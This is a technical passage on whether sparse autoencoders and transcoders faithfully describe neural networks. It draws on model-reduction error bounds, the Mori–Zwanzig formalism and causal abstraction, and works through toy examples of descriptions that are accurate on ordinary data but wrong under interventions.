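*Guaranteed Error Bounds on Approximate Model Abstractions through Reachability Analysis* (Cardelli, Tribastone and colleagues, 2018) changes the equations slightly to make a reduction exact, then bounds the error this introduces. In one example, two variables follow $\dot{x}_2 = 1.99x_1 - x_2$ and $\dot{x}_3 = 2.01x_1 - x_3$. If both 1.99 and 2.01 are replaced with 2, the variables stay equal whenever they start equal. The error is at most a computed "amplifier" times the size of the change, but this guarantee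 covers only small changes.

### What happens in models of cells

Leguizamon-Robayo and colleagues' algorithm works like CLUE, but adds a row to $L$ only if the part of that row outside $L$'s current row space is longer than a tolerance $\varepsilon$.

In the 24-variable receptor model, which has an exact reduction to 19 variables, the observable is the amount of phosphorylation at one site, which ends at about 100. Smaller, approximate reductions behave as follows:

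| Variables kept | Tolerance $\varepsilon$ | Largest error on the way | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.022 | 48.6 | 0.008 |
| 14 | 0.023 | 48.9 | 0.008 |
| 9 | 0.030 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 | 0.129 | 100 | 100 |

With 14 variables, the reduced model reaches the right steady state but is badly wrong before then, so checking only the final value would miss the error. With 9 or 8 variables it fails completely, and a small increase in the tolerance is enough to go from 14 variables to 9.

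A larger reduced model isn't always more accurate. Reducing a 17-variable model of cell death to 12 variables gives a final error of 93%, while reducing it to 2 variables gives a final error of 18%.

Approximate lumping can still greatly shrink a model when exact lumping fails. Leguizamon-Robayo and colleagues took a model of a protein with five binding sites, which has 1,032 variables, and changed its reaction rates at random by up to 5% so that no exact reduction existed. Their algorithm reduced it to 4 variables with a final error of 0.6%.

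### Markov chains

For Markov chains, the error bound grows in proportion to the number of steps. Michel and Siegle (2024), in *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains*, compare two ways of taking a step. Let $P$ be the full chain's transition matrix, $\Pi$ the reduced chain's, and $A$ a matrix that spreads each group's probability over its states in fixed proportions. We can step the reduced chain and then spread the result ($\Pi A$), or spread first and then step the full chain ($AP$). If $e_k$ is the difference between the reduced chain's forecast and the true distribution after $k$ steps, then

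$$\lVert e_k \rVert_1 \le \lVert e_0 \rVert_1 + k\,\lVert \Pi A - AP \rVert_\infty$$

The left side adds up the absolute differences over all states. The last factor is the largest error one step can introduce from any group. Errors from earlier steps don't grow, because applying the same transition matrix to two distributions never increases the total difference between them.

Kemeny and Snell's weather chain, with nice and snowy days merged into "no rain", shows how loose this can be. In the long run there are twice as many snowy days as nice ones, so we can let $A$ split "no rain" in that proportion. The one-step error is then 1/6. Starting from a rainy day, the errors are:

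| Days ahead | Actual error | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.500 |
| 12 | under 0.000001 | 2.000 |

The bound is exact on the first day, and Michel and Siegle prove that for any such reduction, some starting point makes it exact after one step. By day 12 the bound is useless because it is at least 2, the largest possible total difference between two probability distributions. The actual error is almost zero by then, since both chains approach the same long-run frequencies wherever they start.

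Larger models can have much smaller one-step errors. Michel and Siegle reduced a 15,540-state model of two computer clusters to 2,537 groups with a one-step error of 0.0022, so the bound stays below 2 for about 900 steps. Calculating the one-step error directly helps because an estimate based on the algorithm's tolerance can be far too high. In a model of a mobile network, such an estimate put the rate of error growth at 947.1, while the actual rate was 0.057.

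### A bound for layers

We can derive a similar bound for a neural network. As before, $h_\ell$ is the state after layer $\ell$, $E_\ell$ the encoder there, and $G_\ell$ a rule that predicts each code from the previous one. The layer's deviation is the error that $G_\ell$ makes when it starts from the correct code:

$$\delta_\ell = \lVert E_\ell(h_\ell) - G_\ell(E_{\ell-1}(h_{\ell-1})) \rVert$$

Now let the simple rules run on their own. They start from the correct code and produce $z_\ell = G_\ell(z_{\ell-1})$, with total error $e_\ell = \lVert z_\ell - E_\ell(h_\ell) \rVert$. Suppose that each rule has Lipschitz constant $K$, so that it multiplies the distance between two codes by at most $K$. The error after layer $\ell$ is at most the old error times $K$, plus the layer's own deviation:

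$$e_\ell \le K e_{\ell-1} + \delta_\ell$$

Applying this repeatedly from $e_0 = 0$ gives

$$e_n \le \sum_{\ell=1}^{n} K^{\,n-\ell}\,\delta_\ell$$

With a deviation of 0.01 at each of 30 layers, the bound depends heavily on $K$:

| $K$ | Bound after 30 layers |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 1.2 | 11.8 |

If each layer shrinks the errors from earlier layers, most of the final error comes from the last few layers. But if each layer can enlarge those errors by 20%, the first layer's deviation alone could contribute almost 2 to the final error.

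*Model reduction of parametric ordinary differential equations via autoencoders* (Ballini, Gambarini and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of the same form for differential equations. In that bound, errors in the encoder and in the reduced rule grow exponentially with time, while the decoder's error is added only once, because the model decodes only to read off the result. When an SAE's reconstruction replaces an activation inside a language model, the later layers run on the decoded vector, so the decoder's errors can grow too.

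For large transformers, this kind of bound gives almost no information about the actual error. The constant $K$ has to cover the worst pair of states and the worst direction of error, and the bound is calculated as if this worst case happened at every layer. In practice, a layer may shrink errors in the direction that the previous layer stretched most.

The residual stream makes the usual estimate of $K$ worse because an MLP's output is added to its input. The estimate for that step is 1 plus the MLP's own constant, so it is never below 1. An MLP constant of only 0.2 gives $K = 1.2$, the last row of the table. Attention has no single constant that holds for all inputs, because its scores are products of two activations and so become more sensitive as the activations grow.

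For some SAEs and transcoders, no finite $K$ exists. If a JumpReLU latent has a threshold of 0.5, raising its input from 0.5 to 0.5001 raises its value from 0 to 0.5001. A smaller increase still produces a jump of at least 0.5, so no constant is large enough. For a replacement model, we can avoid this by measuring each transcoder's error on the states that the replacement model reaches. $K$ is then a constant of the original network, which has no such jumps. Errors measured on the original network's activations are not enough for this.

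A more useful estimate follows each error through the network. If $d_\ell$ is the error vector that layer $\ell$ introduces and $J_{n\leftarrow\ell}$ is the Jacobian of the layers between $\ell$ and $n$, then for small errors

$$\text{total error} \approx \sum_{\ell=1}^{n} J_{n\leftarrow\ell}\,d_\ell$$

Unlike in the bound, errors in this sum can cancel, and each contributes only to the extent that later layers respond to its direction.

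### Why a small reconstruction error can be the wrong goal

Suppose that an activation contains two independent quantities, $u$ with variance 1 and $v$ with variance 0.0001, and that the next layer reads $u + 100v$. Multiplying $v$ by 100 multiplies its variance by 10,000, so $u$ and $v$ each contribute 1 to the output's variance of 2. Now suppose that we may keep only one variable, and reconstruct the activation from it as accurately as a linear decoder can:

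| Variable kept | Fraction of variance unexplained | Output variance lost |
|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 0.01% | 50% |
| $v$ | 99.99% | 50% |
| $u + 100v$ | 50% | 0% |

Keeping $u$ gives an almost perfect reconstruction but loses half of the output's variance, while keeping $u + 100v$ preserves the output exactly but gives a poor reconstruction. Training an SAE only on reconstruction error would favor keeping $u$.

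Engineers who simplify fluid simulations have the same problem. Their most widely used linear method, proper orthogonal decomposition (another name for principal component analysis), keeps the directions in which the state varies most. Otto, Macchio and Rowley (2023) point out in *Learning Nonlinear Projections for Reduced-Order Modeling of Dynamical Systems using Constrained Autoencoders* that some systems, including certain fluid flows, are highly sensitive to variables that stay small.

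Balanced truncation deals with this by weighing a direction's effect on the output as well as its size. For a linear system with an input and an output, it uses two matrices called Gramians. The controllability Gramian $W_c$ measures how strongly inputs move the state in each direction, and the observability Gramian $W_o$ measures how strongly each direction affects later outputs. The method changes to coordinates in which the two matrices are equal and diagonal. The diagonal entries are the Hankel singular values

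$$\sigma_i = \sqrt{\lambda_i(W_c W_o)}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the $i$-th eigenvalue, from largest to smallest. Balanced truncation keeps the $r$ coordinates with the largest values. A standard theorem says that for a stable system that starts at rest, with input $s$, true output $y$ and reduced output $y_r$,

$$\lVert y - y_r \rVert_2 \le 2\,(\sigma_{r+1} + \dots + \sigma_n)\,\lVert s \rVert_2$$

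Here, a signal's size is the square root of the sum of its squared values over time. Unlike the exponential bounds, this bound does not get worse as time passes.

The same calculation solves the example with $u$ and $v$. The covariance of the activation takes the place of $W_c$, and the next layer's weights give $W_o$:

$$W_c = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.0001 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_o = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 100 \\ 100 & 10{,}000 \end{pmatrix}$$

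The eigenvalues of $W_cW_o$ are 2 and 0, so one variable, $u + 100v$, is enough. Proper orthogonal decomposition uses only $W_c$ and gives $u$ instead.

A version for nonlinear systems uses the covariances of the states and of the output's gradients. Otto and colleagues build a similar idea into an autoencoder's training loss, which penalises reconstruction errors according to their effect on future outputs.

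They also give an example in which a small error reverses a system's behaviour:

$$\dot{x}_1 = 0.1\,x_1(1 - x_1^2), \qquad 0.1\,\dot{x}_2 = x_1^2 - x_2$$

The second variable quickly settles near $x_1^2$, and then $x_1$ slowly moves away from 0 and towards 1 or −1. Suppose that a reduced model has learned the curve $x_2 = 0.95x_1^2 + 0.05$, which is at most about 0.05 from the correct one between −1 and 1. On this curve, $x_2$ is slightly wrong, so the second equation produces a fast vertical correction. Projecting the motion onto the nearest direction along the curve turns part of that correction into horizontal motion:

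$$\dot{x}_1 = \frac{-0.85\,x_1(1 - x_1^2)}{1 + 3.61\,x_1^2}$$

The sign is now negative, so the reduced model moves towards 0 and away from 1 and −1. Projecting vertically instead gives the correct equation for $x_1$. Otto and colleagues note that the usual reconstruction loss tends to make an autoencoder project at right angles to the surface it has learned, the projection that fails here.

### Discarded variables return as memory

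What a description leaves out can also carry information from one step to a later one. The Mori–Zwanzig formalism, which comes from statistical mechanics, makes this precise. Suppose that we want to describe only $a$ in the system

$$a_{n+1} = p\,a_n + q\,b_n, \qquad b_{n+1} = r\,a_n + s\,b_n$$

Solving the second equation for $b_n$ and substituting it into the first gives

$$a_{n+1} = p\,a_n + qr\sum_{m=0}^{n-1} s^{\,n-1-m}\,a_m + q\,s^n\,b_0$$

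This equation is exact, and the only value of $b$ left in it is the starting value, $b_0$. Eliminating the later values of $b$ makes the next value of $a$ depend on all its earlier values. The first term is an ordinary rule for the next step, the sum is a memory term, and the last term, called noise, is the effect of the unknown $b_0$.

How long the memory lasts depends on $s$. If $s = 0.5$, the weight on a past value falls about a thousandfold over ten steps, while if $s = 1$ it never falls. A transformer's residual stream can behave like the $s = 1$ case, because anything a layer adds to it stays until a later layer cancels it. If an SAE leaves out a direction that layer 3 writes to and layer 20 reads, the codes in between may look closed, but the code after layer 20 will depend on what layer 3 wrote.

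Venturi and Li (2022), in *The Mori-Zwanzig formulation of deep learning*, derive the equation for deep networks. Let $g_n$ be the probability distribution of the state after $n$ layers, and let $R_n$ be the operator that carries it through the next layer. An operator $\mathcal{P}_n$ keeps the part of $g_n$ that the description includes, and $\mathcal{Q}_n$ keeps the rest. Then

$$g_{n+1} = R_n \mathcal{P}_n g_n + R_n \sum_{m=0}^{n-1} \Phi(n, m)\,\mathcal{P}_m g_m + R_n\,\Phi(n, 0)\,\mathcal{Q}_0 g_0$$

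where $\Phi(n, m)$ follows the discarded part from layer $m$ to layer $n$. The terms match those of the small example. The equation does not make the problem easier by itself, since computing $\Phi$ means solving another high-dimensional system.

Venturi and Li also give conditions under which the memory fades as the number of layers grows, so that a few recent layers are enough. Their result covers networks with suitable random noise added at the layers, where the memory fades because the noise blurs small differences between states. Language models normally run without such noise, so the result does not show that their memory fades.

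An auditor could test for memory directly by checking whether adding the codes of earlier layers improves a prediction of the next code made from the current code. If it does, the current code is not closed. Cross-layer transcoders include a limited kind of memory because their latents act directly on later layers.

### A deviation that an auditor could measure

We can turn the earlier closure test for SAEs, which runs layer $\ell$ on both a state $h$ and its reconstruction $\hat{h}$, into a deviation by measuring how far apart the next codes are:

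$$\delta_\ell(h) = \lVert E_\ell(F_\ell(\hat{h})) - E_\ell(F_\ell(h)) \rVert_2$$

To compare layers, we can divide the average of $\delta_\ell^2$ by the variance of the correct next code. In the example with $u$ and $v$, an SAE that keeps only $u$ explains 99.99% of the activation's variance, but this ratio is 0.5 if the next SAE records the output.

This denominator can make the score look too good for a transformer. Much of the residual stream passes through a layer unchanged, so the two codes may agree well even if the SAE has lost everything the layer's computation depends on. A stricter score would divide by the average squared size of the change the layer makes to the code, $E_\ell(F_\ell(h)) - E_\ell(h)$.

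Even the stricter score treats equal errors in any two latents as equally serious. If a later layer multiplies one latent by 100 and another by 1, an error in the first has 100 times the effect of an equal error in the second, as with $u + 100v$. Weighting each latent by its effect on a chosen observable would help, but the weights would be right only for that observable.

The score also misses anything that the next SAE does not capture. If every SAE in a network failed to capture the same direction, the codes could deviate almost not at all even though that direction strongly affected the output. The final comparison should therefore use the model's output instead of another code.

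An average over ordinary text can hide rare failures. If the deviation $\delta_\ell$ is 0 on all but one in a million tokens and 100 on that one, its average is only 0.0001. The theorems require a limit on the deviation at every state, which no sample of text can establish. An auditor can report the largest values observed and search for inputs that raise them.

Finally, each measurement starts from a state the original network produced, and the deviation may be larger at the states a reduced model reaches on its own.

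## Whether the description still holds when the network is altered

Researchers who study a network with sparse autoencoders or transcoders also switch a latent off, raise it or swap it for another to see what the network does. These interventions can create states that no text would produce, so a description with exact closure on ordinary text can still give wrong predictions about the altered network.

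Suppose that a layer holds three numbers, $(m, a, b)$, that the next layer computes $y = m + 10(a - b)$, and that $a$ equals $b$ on every input. A description that keeps only $m$ then predicts $y$ perfectly with the rule $y = m$. It puts these two states in one group:

| State $(m, a, b)$ | $y$ | $y$ after setting $a$ to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 3, 3) | 1 | −29 |

The states behave alike until an experimenter sets $a$ to 0. Testing on more text would not reveal the problem, because the rule relies on a regularity that holds in every text. Weak lumpability has the same flaw because it relies on the merged states keeping their usual proportions.

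### Two maps and one requirement

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple model correctly describes a complicated one, including the effects of interventions on it. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops the theory for neural networks. In its causal models, each variable has a mechanism, a function that computes the variable's value from the others. The variables of a neural network are its inputs, neurons and outputs. An intervention replaces some of the mechanisms, in the simplest case with constants.

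Let $N$ be the network and $H$ the simpler model. A map $\tau$ translates states: it turns the values of all variables in $N$ into values for all variables in $H$. A second map, $\omega$, translates interventions on $N$ into interventions on $H$. The simpler model is exact if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(N_i)\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

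where $\mathrm{Solve}$ gives the values of all variables after the model has run. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and summarise the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and run only the simpler model.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small network whose weights they set by hand. It receives two pairs of shapes and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The simpler model checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two answers. Each check corresponds to four hidden neurons in the network.

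An interchange intervention runs the network on one input while copying some internal values from a run on another input. The network outputs "false" for (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square), where only the first pair matches, and for (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle), where only the second pair matches. The simpler model predicts that copying the values of the four neurons for the second pair from the second run into the first will change the output to "true", because both checks then indicate a match, and the network does output "true". The two models agree on all 81 possible inputs and on all of the more than half a million ways to copy both checks from other runs.

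### How this differs from lumping

Lumping is the special case in which every intervention sets a whole layer. With layers $F_\ell$, encoders $E_\ell$ and rules $G_\ell$ as before, suppose we set the state before layer $\ell$ to $h$ and translate this as setting the code there to $E_{\ell-1}(h)$. The requirement on $\tau$ and $\omega$ then becomes the closure condition for sparse autoencoders, $E_\ell(F_\ell(h)) = G_\ell(E_{\ell-1}(h))$. Closure on ordinary text requires this only for the states that text produces, but here it must hold for any state $h$ that an experimenter sets.

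Closure is not enough to handle interventions on part of a layer. The exact lumping of the three-variable system in *CLUE*, with $y_2 = x_2 + 2x_3$, groups the states $(1, 2, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 1)$ together. Setting $x_3$ to 0 leaves $y_2$ at 2 in the first state but lowers it to 0 in the second. The reduced equations still hold after the intervention, but the earlier value of $y$ does not determine where they should restart. No $\omega$ can translate this intervention into one on $y$, so a causal abstraction has to exclude it.

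Such exclusions can hide the problem in the opening example. In Geiger and colleagues' definition of a constructive abstraction, each high-level variable summarises its own group of low-level variables. The abstraction may ignore variables outside these groups, and $\omega$ covers only interventions that set whole groups. By this definition, $y = m$ is an exact abstraction of the example when $a$ and $b$ are ignored, because no permitted intervention sets $a$ alone.

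In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) therefore also disturb the ignored variables and check that the description's predictions still hold. In one test case, similar to the opening example, a hidden path changes the output only when two ignored switches differ, which never happens in ordinary runs. Their score detected the hidden path only when it included these disturbances.

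One study compared more than thirty measures on simulated systems with known explanations, from predator–prey populations to a transistor-level processor, and on six small cases designed to fail. Only the scores that also tested the effect of disturbing variables left out of the explanation caught all six failures. Measures based on matching outputs or on shared information did not catch them consistently. Most of the larger systems had no such variables to disturb, so the evidence for this extra test comes mainly from the small cases.

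An SAE's description of an activation ignores the part that the reconstruction leaves out. To test the description, one would change that part, keep the latent values fixed, and check whether predictions made from the latents still hold.

### Setting a latent

Setting a latent is more complicated than setting a neuron, because a latent's direction involves many neurons and overlaps with other latents' directions. Geiger and colleagues extend the theory to interventions that edit a mechanism instead of replacing it. They define modular features as variables that an experimenter can set independently after a reversible change of coordinates. Setting two different features must give the same result in either order, and setting the same feature twice must leave only the second value in effect.

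Geiger and colleagues list SAEs among the methods for finding such features, but an SAE's latents need not meet the definition. Suppose two latents have the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. Each latent's value is the dot product of its direction with the activation, or 0 if that product is below a threshold of 0.7. The activation $(1, 0)$ then has the code $(1, 0)$. To set a latent, the experimenter adds the required multiple of its direction to the activation, then encodes the result again:

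| Order of interventions | Final activation | Final code |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 2 to 0, then latent 1 to 2 | (2, 0) | (2, 1.2) |
| Latent 1 to 2, then latent 2 to 0 | (1.28, −0.96) | (1.28, 0) |

The result depends on the order, and neither order produces the intended code, $(2, 0)$. An instruction such as "set latent 1 to 2" is therefore incomplete until the experimenter specifies how to change the activation, and that choice is part of $\omega$. The same applies to a transcoder's latents, which do not exist as separate variables in the original network. Ameisen and colleagues' criterion of mechanistic faithfulness is a version of the requirement on $\tau$ and $\omega$, since it compares the effects of the same change in both models.

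### Degrees of faithfulness

Few descriptions of a trained network will pass exactly. Geiger and colleagues therefore grade faithfulness with three choices: a measure $D$ of the distance between two high-level states, a probability distribution $P$ over interventions, and a statistic such as the average. With the average, the score is

$$\mathbb{E}_{i \sim P}\; D\Big(\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(N_i)\big),\ \mathrm{Solve}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big)\Big)$$

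These choices can determine the result. Suppose that in the opening example we also allow interventions on $a$, and translate them as no change to the description. If 1% of the test interventions set $a$ three units above $b$ and the rest leave them equal, the average error is 0.3 and the largest is 30, while a test on ordinary inputs alone finds no error. A reported degree of faithfulness therefore means little unless we know which interventions it covers.

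Interchange intervention accuracy, a common score of this type, is the share of interchange interventions after which the two models give the same output. It does not check internal variables. Méloux and colleagues give an example where the system computes $m = 2x$ and then $z = m + 3$, while a rival description computes $m = 3x$ and then $z = \tfrac{2}{3}m + 3$. If we copy $m$ from one run to another in both models, their outputs still agree. They count the rival as wrong, but if $\tau$ multiplies $m$ by 1.5, the rival is an exact abstraction that uses different units.

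Rare failures also take many tests to find. If a description fails on a fraction $p$ of interventions, about $3/p$ random interventions give a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. For a failure rate of one in a million, that is about three million. Méloux and colleagues observed this kind of scaling in transformers whose weights they compiled from a known sorting program. The number of interventions needed depended on how rare the failure was rather than on how complex the network was.

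### How errors accumulate

Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, prove a bound for a simpler model learned from data. They assume that earlier neurons determine a small number of factors, which in turn determine later neurons. Training fits both relationships to ordinary runs and to runs with interventions.

Let $R$ be the total mean squared error when the learned model predicts each neuron from the correct earlier neurons. Let $\Delta$ be the total mean squared error in the factors when the learned model runs on its own. Then

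$$\Delta \le \lVert M\rVert_1\left(1 + \lVert MN\rVert_1 + \dots + \lVert MN\rVert_1^{\gamma-1}\right)R$$

Here $M$ and $N$ are matrices built from the Lipschitz constants of the learned mechanisms, and $\gamma$ is at most the number of factors. The bound requires these constants to be finite and the network to have no loops. The paper also models the neurons' noise as Gaussian, so a linear function of the training score bounds $\Delta$.

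Like the earlier bound for layers, this one can grow exponentially with depth. For a chain of ten factors with one neuron between each pair, the bound is about 2,000 times $R$ even when every Lipschitz constant is 1, so that no mechanism enlarges an error. Much of this comes from an inequality in the proof that contributes a factor of 2 at every link. Adding the errors before squaring them gives at most 55 times $R$.

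The guarantee bounds the average error over the training distribution of interventions, so it does not limit the error on a new kind of intervention. It also does not apply directly to TopK or JumpReLU encoders, which have no finite Lipschitz constant.

Errors grow more slowly along a chain of descriptions than along a chain of layers. An auditor might describe a network $A$ with a replacement model $B$, and then describe $B$ with a short diagram $C$. Méloux and colleagues prove that

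$$\mathrm{error}(A, C) \le \mathrm{error}(A, B) + \mathrm{error}(B, C)$$

If the replacement model's error relative to the network is 0.10, and the diagram's error relative to the replacement model is 0.05, the diagram's error relative to the network is at most 0.15. The errors are not amplified, because summarising two probability distributions in the same way cannot move them further apart.

This result requires the error to be an average total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It can fail for the KL divergence, the usual measure of behavioural divergence. Suppose the probability of "yes" is 0.5 in the network, 0.1 in the replacement model and 0.01 in the diagram:

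| Comparison | Total variation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Network and replacement model | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Replacement model and diagram | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Network and diagram | 0.49 | 1.61 |

The theorem also requires the interventions that test $C$ against $B$ to be translations of those that test $B$ against $A$. If an auditor checks the transcoders on ordinary text but checks the diagram with strong interventions, adding the two errors does not give a bound.

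### Several mechanisms can pass the same tests

More than one description may pass every test. Suppose that two internal switches, $a$ and $b$, both copy the input, and that the output is on if either switch is on. A circuit that uses only $a$ reproduces the network's behaviour, and so does one that uses only $b$. The two circuits are equally simple, so simplicity is no basis for choosing between them. Switching off $a$ doesn't change the output, because $b$ still copies the input. To recover the full rule, an experimenter must set the switches separately, in every combination.

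*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, distinguishes overdetermination, where several mechanisms are each sufficient for the same behaviour, from underspecification, where many explanations fit the same observations. More varied interventions help against overdetermination, while tighter limits on the permitted explanations help against underspecification.

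The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard brain-scan analysis appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. Interpretability methods, including SAEs and searches for circuits, can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper also cites exhaustive searches of toy models in which Méloux and colleagues found many incompatible circuits for the same behaviour, even after keeping only those that were both faithful and minimal.

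*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical surrogate, a simpler model that researchers fit to answer chosen questions about a network. They must specify a distribution $\mu$ over questions $q$, a set of permitted explanations, and a measure $D$ of error. The error of explanation $e$ is

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\; D\big(q(N),\, S_e(q)\big)$$

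where $q(N)$ is the network's true answer and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation gives. If several explanations share the lowest error, the chosen questions cannot decide between them, and the paper recommends reporting all of them. When some permitted explanation answers every question perfectly, removing questions can only leave the same number of perfect explanations or more.

An SAE's reconstruction loss doesn't measure how the network responds to interventions, which helps explain why SAEs trained from different random starting points can learn different latents. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that the network may run one particular algorithm, whatever tests can show, but points out that researchers who want to find that algorithm still need evidence that singles it out.

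Some ambiguity remains however much we test. Saulus and colleagues show that we can relabel the values of a factor in any reversible way and adjust the mechanisms around it so that no observation of the neurons or intervention on them can distinguish the two versions. An arbitrary relabelling could turn a readable variable into an unreadable one. But if the factors are linear functions of the neurons, and each has at least one neuron that depends on it alone, the only remaining ambiguity is in scale and offset, which is harmless.

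### What a successful prediction adds

Šekrst and Geld (2026) apply a related objection to cross-layer transcoders in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. If researchers accept a transcoder because its outputs match the original network's, the match supports only claims about the original that can be tested by comparing outputs.

We can tell more mechanisms apart by testing outputs after interventions. In another of Méloux and colleagues' examples, the system computes $m = 2x + 1$ and then $y = 1.5m + 0.5$. A rival description computes $y = 3x + 2$ directly from $x$ and leaves out $m$. The two always agree on ordinary inputs. With $x = 1$, both give $y = 5$, but if we set $m$ to 5, the system gives 8 and the rival description still gives 5.

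Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that such tests partly answer their objection. They discuss an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A diagram built from transcoders showed that a latent labelled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" latent with a "California" one, the original model answered "Sacramento".

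The researchers made the prediction using the stand-in and tested it on the original network. A stand-in that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that do not appear, so the test is partly independent of the stand-in. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the problem is "reduced and not removed", because the latents the researchers changed still belong to the transcoder.

A successful prediction is stronger evidence when other mechanisms would be less likely to produce the same result. A vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens, so the model is unlikely to have produced "Sacramento" by chance. But the added direction might promote "Sacramento" directly, without the network looking up California's capital, and this result does not distinguish between the two explanations. A question about the state's largest city could. The same swap should produce "Los Angeles" if the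 latent represents California, but not if it only promotes the name of the capital.

A failed prediction is also ambiguous, because the stand-in may be wrong or another path in the network may have compensated, as $b$ did when $a$ was off. To tell which, an experimenter has to block the other path too, which requires knowing where it is.

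## Tests on networks and data whose true structure is known

Nobody has a complete list of the variables that a trained language model uses, so researchers can't check an SAE's latents or a transcoder's mechanism against the right answer. They can run such checks on small hand-designed networks and on artificial activations generated from a known list of features. They can also test whether the usual scores drop when parts of the SAE, or the whole language model, are random.

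### A transcoder that learns the wrong mechanism

Olah trained transcoders to imitate a layer that replaces each coordinate of its input with its absolute value. Two ReLU units per coordinate do this exactly:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each coordinate of the input is either 0 or a random number between −1 and 1. On such data, the transcoder learns almost exactly these units.

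Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, appear again and again. In a run where $p$ made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra latent that responds to $p$ and outputs $p$:

$$p\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

The original layer has no unit for $p$. The latents for the first three coordinates also changed, so that they stay off when the input is $p$.

The sparsity penalty favours memorising $p$ because the true mechanism needs three active latents to handle $p$, while the memorised version needs only one. If $p$ makes up 5% of the data, memorising it reduces the average number of active latents per input by 0.1. Olah found that memorisation depends on the product of the repetition rate and the penalty strength, as this explanation predicts.

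A simplified transcoder with hand-picked weights shows the harm. It has a latent $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ that adds $(1, 1, 1)$ to the output. It also has a latent $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.6x_2 - 0.6x_3)$ for the first coordinate and similar latents for the second and third.

| Input (first three coordinates) | Layer's output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
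| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 0) |

If inputs like the last one are rare, the average error is tiny. But an experimenter who starts from $p$ and sets $x_3$ to 0 will get the wrong prediction every time.

Olah points out that a transcoder's computation can differ only so much from its layer's, because the transcoder must predict the layer's real output after a single nonlinear step. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that had to produce the same memory contents after every step would probably be the same algorithm.

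### Matching the derivatives

At $p$, the simplified transcoder gives the right output but has the wrong Jacobian. For the first three coordinates, the two Jacobians are

$$J_{\mathrm{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\mathrm{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the layer, each output depends only on its own input. In the transcoder, each output depends on all three.

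The Jacobian, which also provides the test for exact lumping, is a natural way to compare mechanisms. For a ReLU layer it is a sum over the active neurons:

$$J(x) = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} d_i\, e_i^{\top}$$

where $e_i$ holds neuron $i$'s input weights and $d_i$ its output weights. Renumbering the neurons changes the weight matrices but not this sum. Nor does doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights.

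Olah therefore added a penalty, called Jacobian matching, to the transcoder's training loss:

$$\lVert J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{TC}} \rVert_F^2$$

This is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two matrices. Computing it in full would take a great deal of computation for a large layer. A faster method multiplies both matrices by a random vector $v$ and compares the results, since the average of $\lVert J_{\mathrm{MLP}}v - J_{\mathrm{TC}}v \rVert_2^2$ over many such vectors is proportional to the full penalty. In the toy model, Jacobian matching removed the latent for $p$, but the latents for its three coordinates were still slightly inaccurate.

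A transcoder can exploit this penalty by using latents with large weights and very negative biases. For example, the latent $\mathrm{ReLU}(100x - 99.99)$ has the value 0.01 at $x = 1$. With an output weight of 0.01, it adds only 0.0001 to the output but 1 to the derivative. A sparsity penalty on the sum of the latents' values barely discourages this, because the latent adds only 0.01 to the sum. A penalty on the number of active latents would count it in full. Olah's sparsity penalty uses the tanh function, which levels off for large values and so comes closer to a count, and this reduced the problem. Another option is to penalise each latent's contribution to the Jacobian directly.

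Matching the network's Jacobian perfectly may not be desirable if the network uses superposition. Suppose a network spreads one feature over ten neurons, which also help to represent other features. When that feature is active, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large component for it and nine small ones for the other features those neurons help represent. A transcoder that matched the small components would be copying interference.

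Olah compares the note to a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting and asks readers to treat its claims with "low confidence throughout". The toy model proves that an accurate transcoder can have the wrong mechanism, but it doesn't show how often this happens in language models. Even a latent that responds to one memorised sentence might be faithful, because language models also memorise some text. One way to look for the problem in real models is to compare Jacobians, as *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) does for Google's Gemma 3.

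### Good reconstruction without the true features

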